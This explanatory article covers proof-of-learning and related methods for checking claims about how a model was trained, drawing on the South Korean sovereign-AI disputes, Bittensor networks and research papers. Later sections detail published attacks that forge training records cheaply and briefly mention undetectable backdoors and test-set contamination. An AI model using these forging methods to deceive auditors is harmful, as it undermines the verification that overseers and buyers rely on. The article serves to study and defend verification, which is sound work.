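# Proof-of-learning and the checking of claimed model quality

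## What can be checked about a trained model, and why not simply retrain it?

Proof-of-learning is a method for showing that a party carried out the computation needed to train a machine-learning model. The party keeps a log during training, and someone else later checks parts of it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced the idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) by analogy with proof-of-work, the puzzles that Bitcoin's operators solve to show that they have spent computing power. Proof-of-learning belongs to a larger group of techniques for checking claims about how a developer trained a model and how well the model performs. Checkers rarely have the resources to train the model themselves, so a check is useful only if it takes much less computation than the training did.

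Gradients, a marketplace for customised AI models, is one place where trained models need checking. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays its members for machine-learning work. A customer supplies a dataset and chooses an existing model, and the network fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on that data. In the original design, according to *Gradients* (Subia-Waud, 2025), the network sent each language-model job to between 10 and 20 independent competitors, who chose their own methods and had several hours to return a finished model. Each job cost the customer roughly $100 to $500, depending on the model's size, according to Learn Bittensor's *Gradients* page.

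Each competitor sent back a file of weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The buyer cannot tell from such a file how the sender made it. The sender may have trained the model carefully, stopped early, or copied a rival's file and altered it slightly. Gradients didn't need to know which, because it paid for results and scored every file on examples the competitors had never seen. Many other buyers, courts and regulators need to know more than the score.

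Four roles recur in these cases. The trainer, called the "prover" in many papers and the "miner" in Bittensor networks, claims to have trained the model and must support that claim. The verifier checks the claim. A validator is a verifier who belongs to a network and is paid to score other members' models or updates. A challenger formally disputes a claim that a trainer has posted.

### Four claims that can come apart

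A trainer who hands over a model may be making any of four claims about it:

- The computation claim: the trainer carried out the training it describes, with the settings it describes.
- The data claim: the training used the stated data and no other.
- The priority claim: the trainer did this before anyone else who now claims the model.
- The quality claim: the model reaches a stated score on a stated test.

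In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry had to rule separately on two of these claims, one about a model's quality and the other about the computation that produced it. Five consortia were competing for state support to build large general-purpose models, and the ministry required each to train its model from newly initialised weights. Naver Cloud's entry was among the four that passed on performance, according to Venture Square. *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the ministry disqualified it anyway. Naver had taken its video and audio encoders, the components that turn images and sound into numbers for the rest of the model, from an existing open model and left their weights frozen, as its own technical report stated. In a briefing that Inven Global (2026) published in *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, the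 ministry objected to "free-riding on someone else's training experience". NC AI was eliminated in the same round because its scores were too low, although the ministry found that every team except Naver had trained its own weights.

The claim about training data can be false even when the computation is genuine. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a trainer who adds undeclared data, such as questions from a test that others will later use to evaluate the model. The model's high score is real, but it no longer measures how well the model handles questions it has not seen. The trainer could also falsely claim to have withheld data that it used.

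A thief who steals both the weights and the training log can claim to have trained the model, because every step in the log is correct. Jia and colleagues therefore have the trainer encrypt the log so that only the verifier can read it, then sign the encrypted log and publish it with a timestamp. In another attack they describe, the thief trains a stolen model for a few more steps, logs only those, and claims that the run began from a "lucky" set of random weights. Those steps would pass any recomputation, so the verifier must also check where the starting weights came from.

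### Training steps, checkpoints and commitments

Training usually begins from random weights and improves them in small moves. At each training step the trainer takes a batch, a small random selection of the training examples, and measures the model's average error on it, which practitioners call the loss. The trainer then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. In symbols,

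$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \, g_{t-1}$

where $W_t$ stands for all the weights after step $t$, $g_{t-1}$ for the gradient at the previous weights, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a setting that fixes the size of the move. This is gradient descent. In one of Jia and colleagues' experiments the training set held 50,000 images and each batch held 128, so one pass through the data took 390 steps. They made 200 passes, or 78,000 steps, for a model that is tiny by present standards.

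In this formula, each step depends only on the state just before it and on the batch, so a verifier who has the right saved state can recompute step 40,000 without repeating the 39,999 before it. This is why checkpoints, copies of the training state saved at chosen steps, are important. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what a checkpoint must hold besides the weights for someone to resume the run faithfully: the running averages that modern versions of gradient descent keep, the state of the random number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data.

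Saved checkpoints are weak evidence if the trainer can rewrite them after learning which ones the verifier will inspect. Commitments prevent this. The trainer runs each checkpoint file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. The trainer publishes the fingerprint immediately and the file later, if anyone asks. The verifier then hashes the file and checks that the result matches the published fingerprint. Xia and colleagues mix a random string into each record before hashing it, so that outsiders can't guess the contents by hashing likely candidates.

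For thousands of records, the trainer can use a Merkle tree. The trainer hashes each record, hashes the resulting fingerprints together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the trainer to every record in the tree. To show that a particular record was included, the trainer reveals the record and the neighbouring fingerprint at each level below the root. For the 78,000 steps above, that is 17 fingerprints, about half a kilobyte.

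A commitment does not prove that a record is true, because a trainer can compute a valid root for an invented log as easily as for an honest one. Xia and colleagues stress that a valid hash does not certify that anyone ran the training. A commitment only forces the trainer to fix the record before being questioned about it. If the commitment has a reliable date, it also shows that the trainer held the record by that date, as the priority claim requires.

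### Where the question arises

The literature first considered ownership disputes. Jia and colleagues imagined that a model is stolen or copied, two parties claim to have made it, and a court or other trusted arbiter must decide between them. In another dispute from the Korean competition, the head of a startup alleged on 1 January 2026 that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was reworked from a Chinese company's model, based on similarities in one small group of weights. Digital Today reported that Upstage's chief executive replied that the group made up about 0.0004 percent of the model and tends to look alike in models with no common origin. The next day he showed training logs and checkpoints to some 70 people from industry and government, and the ministry later accepted that the company had trained its own weights. In Naver's case, the same kind of comparison had correctly indicated copying.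 Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reported a similarity of 99.51 percent for the vision encoder. Comparing finished weights can thus detect plain copying, but it can also raise a false alarm, and a training record is the natural way to answer one.

In the common case of outsourced training, a client without its own hardware pays a provider to fine-tune a model. Xia and colleagues note that the provider may skip updates, change the settings or fabricate the log, and that the client cannot tell whether it did from the delivered model and a plausible loss curve. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers a harder case, in which the model is proprietary and the client never receives the weights.

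Open networks let strangers contribute models or training updates. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 37 Incentive Mechanism* page describes a Bittensor network where trainers publish models on the sharing site Hugging Face, validators download and score them, and only the top model in each competition earns a reward. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which strangers trained a single model together on machines whose owners could join and leave freely. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Updates had to be checked during training because each accepted update went into the shared copy from which all participants continued. In each round, a validator scored the submissions and chose which ones to include.

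Public authorities may also need to check how a model was trained. In *SoK*, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues examine federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. They argue that the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation require these organisations to show that the training process itself complied with the policies they declared. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list proof-of-learning and the verification of training data as unsolved problems on which regulation may come to depend. If two states agreed to limit what they train, each would also want evidence for the other's account of its training runs, but neither would willingly hand over its data and weights.

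### Why retraining is a poor check

The obvious test is to repeat the training with the same recipe and see whether the same model comes out, but this is too expensive for a large model. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 250B* page gives that model's training time as two million GPU-hours, or 83 days on a thousand of the specialised chips. Repeating small jobs can also be expensive. A Gradients text job could run for up to ten hours, so repeating the work of 15 competitors might have taken 150 hours of computing to settle one order worth a few hundred dollars. The network has since moved the training in-house. In July 2025 it began running tournaments in which competitors submit their code and the main validator runs it on its own machines, and in October 2025 it switched to tournaments entirely. Learn Bittensor gives customers' privacy as a reason. The arrangement also removes any doubt about whether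 the computation happened, but only because the network now pays for the computing itself, which is feasible for jobs that last hours.

Scientific publishing has a similar problem. Liu and Sharma point out that checking now falls to readers, who would have to reproduce expensive runs, while a single conference can receive 60,000 submissions in a year. They want to move this work to the trainer, who is already running the computation and can record evidence during the run.

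A verifier who repeats a training run may still get very different weights. Jia and colleagues retrained the small image classifier described above with the same starting weights, settings and batches in the same order. The distance between the new and old final weights was about 0.96 times the distance between two models trained from different starting weights on different batches. Tiny differences in how hardware and low-level software do arithmetic had built up over thousands of steps. When they instead recomputed one step at a time, each from the recorded weights, the distance fell to about 0.001 on the same scale.

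This drift makes the simple test unworkable, because a verifier who compares weights must set a tolerance, the largest difference to accept. A tolerance loose enough to pass an honest rerun of the whole training would be within 5 percent of one that passes an unrelated model. Forcing the software to use repeatable operations cut the distance only to about 0.57 in the same experiment, slowed training, and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. More recently, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on language models of 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit. Their result suggests that the drift is avoidable where the verifier can closely control the computing environment, though a full rerun would still take as much computation as the original training.

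If the verifier retrains the model and compares scores instead of weights, a retrained model that scores as well as the original shows only that the training recipe works. A thief who had stolen the recipe along with the model would also pass this test.

### Checking the process and checking the result

Practical methods avoid the full rerun in two ways. Some check the process, with the trainer supplying evidence about how the training went and the verifier testing part of it, for instance by replay (recomputing selected steps from a checkpoint and comparing the outcome with the record). Others check the result, with the verifier scoring the finished model on a held-out test set, examples kept from the trainer. *SEDULity* (2025) makes the same distinction for blockchain systems, between proving performance and proving that the exact computation took place.

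Process checks provide evidence about the computation claim and, with suitable commitments, about the data and priority claims. They are demanding for the trainer, who has to keep records from the start and usually has to reveal some checkpoints and batches to the verifier. They also don't measure quality. If the agreed dataset contains harmful examples, a faithful run on it passes replay, and Xia and colleagues say their audit can't catch that case.

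Result checks need far less cooperation, and Rizzini and colleagues say standard evaluation can often assess model quality efficiently. *Refereed Learning* (2025) treats checking a performance claim as a hard problem even when the verifier has the model's code. They probably disagree because of differences in access to data. A verifier with plenty of fresh, correctly labelled examples can run the test, while one whose trainer has much better access to the data cannot. Even a verifier with enough data learns little from scores about what else the model may do. Rizzini and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) that no efficient test can detect.

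Some designs combine proof of training with later checks. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and provides a cryptographic proof that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request other computations on the committed data and weights, such as a test of a particular property, without repeating the training.

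## How does a proof-of-learning record work?

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to meet two requirements. On average, checking a training record should take no more computation than the training did, and forging one should take at least as much. To meet the first requirement, the trainer saves enough during the run for a verifier to recompute short stretches of it later. The second is harder to meet because it depends on how much work a thief would need to invent a believable history for a model that someone else trained. Jia and colleagues support it with an argument and some experiments but do not prove it.

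The threat model assumes that the forger has the final weights, the architecture, the settings and the whole training dataset, which the forger may alter. The forger lacks only the trainer's random choices, meaning the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the small arithmetic noise of the trainer's hardware. The threat model also assumes an honest verifier. This matters because the verifier ends up holding the model's entire training history and could use it to claim the model too.

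### What the trainer saves

The record has four parts:

- The weights, saved every $k$ steps. The number $k$ is the checkpointing interval.
- The batch indices, which list the training examples that went into each step.
- The data signatures, which are hashes of the examples in each batch.
- The settings: the learning rate at each step, the loss function, the architecture, the variant of gradient descent, and the method of drawing the starting weights.

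The weights take up nearly all the space in the record. For the run of 78,000 steps with 128 images in each batch, the indices are about ten million numbers and the hashes take up about 2.5 megabytes. The code that Jia and colleagues released also saves the running average of past gradients with each checkpoint. The trainer only adds logging, so the training procedure and the finished model stay the same.

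A trainer who keeps the data private can publish only the hashes and hand over the examples when a verifier asks for them, which is called lazy verification. The hashes prevent a dishonest trainer from inventing a sequence of checkpoints and then, once challenged, constructing a dataset that makes the sequence look right.

The trainer then encrypts, signs and timestamps the record so that a thief cannot copy it or claim to have had it first. The trainer encrypts it with the verifier's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a file that only the verifier can decrypt. In a dispute, the verifier checks the signature, decrypts the record and begins with the weights at step zero.

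### Checking where the run began

The verifier must first rule out the "lucky" start, that is, stolen weights presented as a random draw. Honest random weights come from a known distribution, usually a bell curve or a flat range centred on zero, whose width depends on the size of the layer (one of the successive blocks of weights in the network). The trainer has to name the distribution from a public list. The verifier then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer. The test sorts the layer's weights, computes for each value $x$ the share of weights at or below it, $F_n(x)$, and compares this with the share $F(x)$ that the named distribution predicts. The largest gap is the test statistic:

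$D = \max_x |F_n(x) - F(x)|$

The verifier uses $D$ and the number of weights to compute a p-value, the probability that truly random weights would show a gap at least that large. If the p-value is below 0.01 in any layer, the verifier rejects the record.

Training quickly disturbs the distribution. In the designers' experiments, seven steps on average pushed at least one layer of a small image classifier below the threshold, and a single step did so for a larger one. At that point, the two models scored 10.5 and 1.1 percent on tests where guessing gives 10 and 1 percent, so a thief cannot use ordinary training to make weights useful and still pass them off as random. However, the test sorts the weights, which discards their positions, so it cannot detect whether somebody has arranged random-looking values deliberately.

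The test of the starting weights can also reject honest trainers. The released code tests each layer separately and fails the record if the lowest p-value is under 0.01. For a network with 20 layers of weights, that rule would reject about 18 percent of genuinely random starts ($1 - 0.99^{20}$). To avoid this, a trainer can test the weights before training and draw new ones if they fail, or the verifier can lower the threshold to allow for the number of layers.

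Most training today starts from an existing model, for which the test is useless. The trainer must then supply a previously published record for that model and for each earlier model it was built from, back to a random start. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. A verifier keeps a list of records that have already passed, so it can look up a known ancestor instead of checking it again. The chance that the whole chain passes is the product of the chances for its records. If an honest record passes 95 percent of the time, a chain of ten passes about 60 percent of the time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this limits long chains.

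A more immediate obstacle is that few chains of records include the starting model's own training. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that developers of open-weight models generally release only the final checkpoint. The missing record matters most in ownership disputes. It matters less when a client pays for fine-tuning, because the client has usually chosen the starting model and holds a copy, which the verifier can compare with the first checkpoint.

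### Choosing which steps to replay

Once the start is settled, the verifier compares each checkpoint with the next. This takes only subtraction and no training. Within each epoch, or pass through the data, the verifier ranks the intervals by how far the weights moved and picks the $Q$ largest moves. For each one the verifier checks the batch data against the hashes, loads the checkpoint $W_t$, trains for $k$ steps with the recorded batches and settings, and arrives at replayed weights $W'_{t+k}$. The interval passes if

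$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$

where $d$ is a measure of distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance. A single failure rejects the record.

The verifier favors large steps because a forger who saves work usually has to make a large jump somewhere. Honest steps tend to be small, since large ones overshoot. Jia and colleagues tested this on a spliced record. Acting as a thief, they fine-tuned the stolen model for one epoch, trained an unrelated model for a while from a genuine random start, and joined the two logs. Every step is real except the one at the join, where the weights jump about as far as the distance between two unrelated models. That jump is much larger than any honest step, so replaying the single largest step in each epoch exposes the splice. Replaying 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of including it.

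A forger who knows the rule can exploit it by training with an extremely high learning rate for $Q$ steps in every epoch. These steps produce very large updates that are still computed correctly, so the verifier uses all its checks on them and never examines the false join. The designers recognized this attack and proposed increasing $Q$, also checking some randomly chosen steps, or testing the checkpoints' accuracy, which such large updates would probably ruin. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that checking a subset of steps by this rule lets an adversary choose which steps the verifier checks. The rule also has a practical drawback, because the verifier needs every checkpoint to rank the steps.

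### Replay error and the tolerance

Honest replays don't exactly reproduce the recorded weights because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 because the format can't store the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1, so the order matters. A graphics processor splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware, so the last digits can differ between two machines or between two runs on one machine.

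Jia and colleagues model this disagreement as a random term added independently at each step. They prove that, under this model, the entropy of the whole path, a measure of its uncertainty, grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. The scheme checks the run in pieces because replaying an interval from the recorded checkpoint resets the accumulated disagreement to zero.

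Jia and colleagues used ResNet-20, trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 image collection, as the small image classifier in their retraining test. They made the same measurements on the much larger ResNet-50, trained for the same number of steps on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They compared replay errors with the reference distance $d_{\text{ref}}$, the average distance between two independently trained models of the same design. The table, drawn from their results, uses ordinary straight-line distance and gives replay errors as fractions of $d_{\text{ref}}$.

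| | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distance, in raw units | 71.4 | 58.2 |
| Largest error, replaying single steps | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Error, rerunning all 78,000 steps | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Error, rerunning with repeatable operations | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The software's repeatable mode made no difference for ResNet-50. The designers suspect that the mode doesn't control the main source of noise in that network.

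A usable tolerance has to exceed the largest replay error and stay below the reference distance:

$\max_t \, d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$

The gap between the two limits is several hundredfold for single steps and narrows as the interval lengthens and noise builds up. Even with one checkpoint per epoch, the ResNet-20 error stayed below 0.57, the error of a full rerun with repeatable operations. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) say in their plain-language account, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, that they set the tolerance about a hundred times smaller than the reference distance. For ResNet-20 that is roughly 0.7 units, ten times the single-step error. The default tolerance in their released code is 10 units, fourteen times looser.

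The reference distance is a loose upper limit on the tolerance. It measures how far apart two complete, unrelated runs finish, but a forger has to fool the verifier over only one interval, in which honest weights move far less. The designers' rule of thumb, to set the tolerance at the average size of a few updates, also risks accepting forgeries. If the interval is one step, a forged record in which the weights never move would differ from an honest replay by about one update, which is right at the edge of acceptance.

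Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, avoid this by dividing the replay error by the distance that the replayed segment covered. A perfect match scores 0, and a record showing no change in the weights scores 1. They replay segments of the verifier's own honest run and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error found there. For one type of network, the tolerance could still be very loose. Convolutions, the sliding-filter operations common in image models, did not repeat exactly on their graphics processor, and the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one case, the forger had computed only the first 35 steps of a 50-step segment, and the segment passed with an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65.

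Calibration also reduces the computation that the method is meant to save, because estimating the reference distance takes at least two complete training runs. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on small models, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mostly because the verifier trained a reference model. Replaying the ten selected segments took under a second and a half. Verification therefore saves computation only if the verifier can use one calibration for many records or get the tolerance from elsewhere. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law might prescribe acceptable ranges.

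Removing the noise would make the tolerance unnecessary. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on every machine. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, and released a checkpoint for every 100 steps together with the data and code. They also had to standardize how machines round a multiplication followed by an addition, make all machines treat extremely small numbers as zero, and compute each random number directly from a seed and a position. Anyone can now replay a step of that run on an Nvidia or Apple graphics processor, or on an ordinary computer processor, and compare the result bit for bit. The fixed order is slower than the order the hardware would otherwise use, and a trainer must adopt it from the start, so the records of finished runs still need the tolerance.

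Exact repetition would also make the record smaller. Jia and colleagues considered storing hashes instead of weights but dropped the idea, because a noisy replay would never match the hashes, and hashes can't show whether two sets of weights are within a tolerance. With exact replay, the verifier would only need to check that the hashes are equal.

### What a check costs

The cost formulas are short. With $E$ epochs of $S$ steps each, the trainer stores $ES/k$ copies of the weights and the verifier replays $E \cdot Q \cdot k$ steps. As a share of the training, the replay comes to

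$\frac{E \cdot Q \cdot k}{E \cdot S} = \frac{Qk}{S}$

A shorter interval thus makes the record larger and the check cheaper, and the product of the two costs stays the same. ResNet-20 has 0.27 million weights, according to *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which is about 1.08 megabytes at four bytes each. For the CIFAR-10 run with $Q = 1$ the figures are:

| Checkpoint every | Copies | Storage | Steps replayed | Share of training | Share of images the verifier sees |
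|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 steps (one epoch) | 200 | 216 MB | 78,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 steps | 6,500 | 7.0 GB | 2,400 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| 1 step | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.26% | 40% |

Jia and colleagues observe that trainers commonly save a checkpoint every epoch, so a record at that interval needs no extra storage, and its replay error is tolerable. But each epoch then contains only one interval, so checking the largest move in every epoch means repeating the entire run. With the released code's defaults, a checkpoint every 100 steps and the two largest moves checked per epoch, the verifier replays about half of the training. Reducing the verifier's work substantially requires something like the 12-step interval, which takes more than thirty times the storage of ordinary checkpoints.

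The storage figures cover only the weights. Saving the running average of past gradients as well doubles them, while storing each number in two bytes instead of four halves them, with little added error according to the designers. This much storage is manageable for a small classifier. But for a model with 72 billion weights, the size of Covenant-72B, one copy at two bytes per weight takes 144 gigabytes, and 6,500 copies would take more than 900 terabytes. Nguyen and colleagues have the trainer publish one Merkle root for each epoch's checkpoints, keep the segments randomly selected for checking, and delete the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests.

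The last column of the table follows from another of Jia and colleagues' formulas. The trainer shuffles the data anew in each epoch, so the checked interval exposes a fresh selection of images each time, and after $E$ epochs the verifier has seen an expected share

$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^E$

of the dataset. At the 12-step interval the verifier sees 1,536 images in each epoch, about 3 percent, and over 200 epochs almost all 50,000. A trainer with confidential data therefore gains very little privacy from the fact that the verifier replays only a small part of the run. The designers suggest cryptographic methods that let the two parties compute jointly without sharing the data, at extra computing cost.

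### Why not build the record backwards?

A thief who has the final weights but no record could try to work from the end. A forward step is a direct calculation. To go backwards, the thief knows $W_t$ and must find earlier weights $W_{t-1}$ that satisfy

$W_{t-1} - W_t - \eta \, g(W_{t-1}) = 0$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g(W_{t-1})$ the gradient at the unknown weights. Because the unknown appears inside the gradient, no formula gives the answer for a deep network, and the thief has to guess, test and correct the guess. Testing even one guess means computing a gradient, which is the main work of a training step. So each backward step costs at least as much as a forward one, and a forged record as long as the original costs at least as much as training.

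Jia and colleagues conjecture that inverting a training sequence by numerical root-finding, which repeatedly guesses and corrects, always takes at least as much computation as training the same model. In their tests on a small digit-recognition network, the solver computed at least ten times as many gradients as ordinary training. The thief could reduce the computation by taking fewer, larger backward steps, so the researchers also tried higher learning rates. The error grew rapidly once the rate exceeded 0.0001.

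They also ran the two ResNets backwards for 50 steps. The replay errors were 0.048 of the reference distance for ResNet-20 and 0.016 for ResNet-50, against 0.001 and 0.002 for honest single steps. Whether a verifier would notice depends on the tolerance. In raw units the ResNet-20 error is about 3.4, which is above a tolerance of 0.7 but below the released code's default of 10. The code can also measure the largest change in any single weight. The forgery's error on that measure was about 0.5, so the default limit of 0.1 would have caught it. The thief's backward run must also end at weights that look random, but these runs failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test badly.

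The equation describes plain gradient descent, but the released code trains both classifiers with momentum. Each step moves the weights by the velocity, a running average of past gradients. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) shows that training with momentum is exactly reversible if the arithmetic is exact. Subtracting the scaled velocity recovers the earlier weights, and one gradient computed there recovers the earlier velocity, with no guessing. A backward step therefore takes about as much computation as a forward step, which agrees with the conjecture but removes the large safety margin seen in the experiments. The reversal needs the final velocity and the batches in their original order, both of which the trainer keeps secret. A thief could make them up, but the reversal would still have to end at random-looking weights and a velocity of zero.

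The thief's other option is to train forwards from a random start while steering towards the stolen weights, for example by adding a loss term that penalises distance from them. The designers answer that the verifier accepts only known training methods, and that a loss function containing the final weights would reveal the theft. They add that the thief can't easily hide the steering in the data, because the penalty doesn't depend on the data and so provides no gradient for adjusting the data.

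All of this assumes that a forger has to produce as many steps as the honest trainer did and get each one right, but the verifier enforces neither condition. A record can be shorter than the original run, and it only has to match within the tolerance at the points the verifier checks. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and Fang and colleagues exploited this to attack the scheme without reversing the training. Fang and colleagues found no practical attack on the claim that final weights don't help a forger reconstruct a history, but they could not prove the claim either. A proof would require knowing whether only one training path can lead to a given set of final weights, which is an open problem in learning theory.

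## Can a training record be faked?

A cheat can fake a record made to the 2021 design, in some settings with less than one percent of the computation that honest training takes. The design has three weaknesses. A verifier who tolerates hardware noise also tolerates small invented steps. A verifier who follows a known rule for choosing which steps to replay lets the cheat control that choice. And nobody has proved that a thief who holds the final weights has no shortcut to a valid history. Researchers have built working spoofs that exploit the first two weaknesses, but none so far that uses such a shortcut.

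### Small steps that pass as noise

Rui Zhang, Jian Liu and colleagues at Zhejiang University published the earliest attacks in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They built on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier err. In their attacks, the forger alters training images to control how a training step changes the weights.

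In the simplest version, the forger trains an unrelated model for a while and then tries to alter one batch so that a single training step on it produces the stolen weights. This single-jump attack failed. After about as much computing time as honest training takes, its replay error on CIFAR-10 was 0.28 of the reference distance, against 0.03 for an honest record. Fang and colleagues could not make it work either. They note that a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, all whole numbers, while the step has to move all 270,000 weights of ResNet-20 to chosen values. That comparison understates the forger's options a little, since a batch of 128 images has about 393,000 pixel values. But ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights, far too many for one batch to control.

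Zhang and colleagues' successful attack aims for almost no movement at all. The forger invents a line of checkpoints from a random-looking start to the stolen weights, spaced so closely that each lies within the tolerance of the next. The forger then alters the images until training on them barely moves the model. When the verifier replays an interval from $W_t$, the result $W'_{t+k}$ stays close to $W_t$. Because a detour is never shorter than the direct route, the replay error has an upper limit:

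$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le d(W'_{t+k}, W_t) + d(W_t, W_{t+k})$

Both terms on the right are small, so the interval passes even though no training connects the two checkpoints. If the starting weights are one reference distance from the stolen weights and the tolerance is a tenth of that distance, the forger needs just over ten intervals to get from one to the other. A genuine record of 78,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps has 780 intervals. To make the false starting weights pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, Zhang and colleagues drew values from the proper distribution and then arranged them to lie near the stolen weights.

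Altering the images takes computation. Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations for each forged step, so forging takes less computation than the honest 78,000-step run only if the false record has fewer than about 2,516 steps. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 forged steps were enough to give smaller replay errors than an honest record, and by this count they took 40 percent as much computation as honest training. The team also timed this small-step attack and a faster version that alters all the batches in an interval together. From those timings, the table gives a rough estimate of forging time as a fraction of honest training time. It divides the length of the shortest successful forgery by the length at which forging took as long as honest training, assuming that time grows in proportion to length.

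| Model and data | Small-step attack | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 25% | 17% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 76% | 38% |
| ResNet-18, ten classes of ImageNet | 17% | 3% |

Forging still took less time than honest training when the forgers used the slowest of four graphics processors and the honest trainer used the fastest. The forgers could also make the accuracy of the invented checkpoints rise much as it does in honest training, which defeats the accuracy check that Jia and colleagues had suggested. They also succeeded with images that the honest trainer had never used, so a verifier who compared the two datasets would not find that one was a doctored copy of the other.

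Fang, Jia and colleagues, a group that included several of the original designers, answered in a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* They observed that honest replays had errors about ten times smaller in the attack experiments than in their own. They suspected that Zhang's team had created and checked the records on the same machine, which a real forger could not count on. They also objected that the attackers had chosen the checkpointing interval, which is the verifier's decision. In their follow-up paper, Fang and colleagues found that the CIFAR-100 attack depended on a tolerance of 0.1 of the reference distance at an interval of 100 steps. The attack failed when they reduced both tenfold.

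The objection is fair, but it doesn't save the scheme as people would probably use it. The designers' released code defaults to an interval of 100 steps, and an interval of 10 takes ten times the storage. The two teams also disagree about how much computation a forgery takes. Fang and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, each one run of the model over a batch. An honest step takes about three. By their timing, one round of altering images takes 43, and Zhang's team reported needing ten rounds. At that rate, a 1,000-step forgery would take about 1.8 times as much computation as honest training, which contradicts the timings behind the table.

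The dispute matters less because Fang and colleagues then found a spoof that takes much less computation. The forger again invents closely spaced checkpoints but leaves the images unchanged and declares a learning rate so small that no batch could noticeably move the weights. Each invented checkpoint takes at most the computation of one forward pass, while an honest interval of 100 steps takes that of 300 forward passes. The spoof therefore takes at most 0.3 percent of the computation of honest training at that interval, and about 3 percent at an interval of 10. It passed even when the verifier replayed every interval with a tolerance of 0.008. Lowering a fixed tolerance stops it only when the tolerance is so tight that honest records fail too. Publishing hashes of the training data instead of the data itself, which the designers had described in the blog post as an easy fix, doesn't help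 against this spoof, since the forger can commit to any data.

A tolerance that shrinks with the size of the step does help. If $g$ is the recorded change in the weights over an interval and $g'$ the replayed change, Fang and colleagues propose accepting the interval only if

$\|g - g'\| < \alpha \, \min(\|g\|, \|g'\|)$

With $\alpha = 1$, the error must be smaller than both the recorded change and the replayed change. The error is then the shortest side of the triangle the three form, so the two changes point within 60 degrees of each other. In the tiny-learning-rate spoof, the replayed change is almost zero and the error is nearly as large as the recorded change, so the interval fails. The rule rejected both this spoof and the small-step spoof, and it accepted honest models trained at a hundredth of the usual learning rate in all five trials. Nguyen and colleagues later divided the error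 by the distance covered, following similar reasoning.

Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every step has a smallest tolerance that still accepts a chosen share of honest replays. They don't claim that their own rule gives this smallest tolerance. Calculating it would require a good enough model of how noise behaves on the trainer's particular hardware and software, which nobody has.

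### A checking rule that the cheat can steer

Under the original rule, the verifier replays only the $Q$ largest updates in each epoch. Jia and colleagues had foreseen a decoy attack on this rule, and Fang and colleagues built it. They set $Q$ to 5 and placed five large, genuine updates among invented checkpoints in each epoch of the record. The verifier chose the genuine updates every time.

The forger has to train for exactly as many steps as the verifier replays, which is a share $Qk/S$ of honest training. The remaining checkpoints take almost no computation to forge. If the verifier replays less to save work, the forger also has less work to do. For example, if the verifier replays one 12-step interval per epoch of 390 steps, the forger does about 3 percent of the training. The attack works only if the verifier's $Q$ is no higher than the forger expects. A verifier could keep $Q$ secret,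 but that is difficult for a court or an open network, whose rules are usually public.

To rule out such attacks, the verifier would need to check what Fang and colleagues call a representative subset, a group of steps that always includes an invalid one if the record contains any. The whole record is one, but nobody knows how to pick a smaller one, or whether one exists. Fang and colleagues argue that a selection rule would have to consider how updates depend on one another, because the size of a single update is weak evidence of whether the steps before it were genuine.

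### Does knowing the final weights help?

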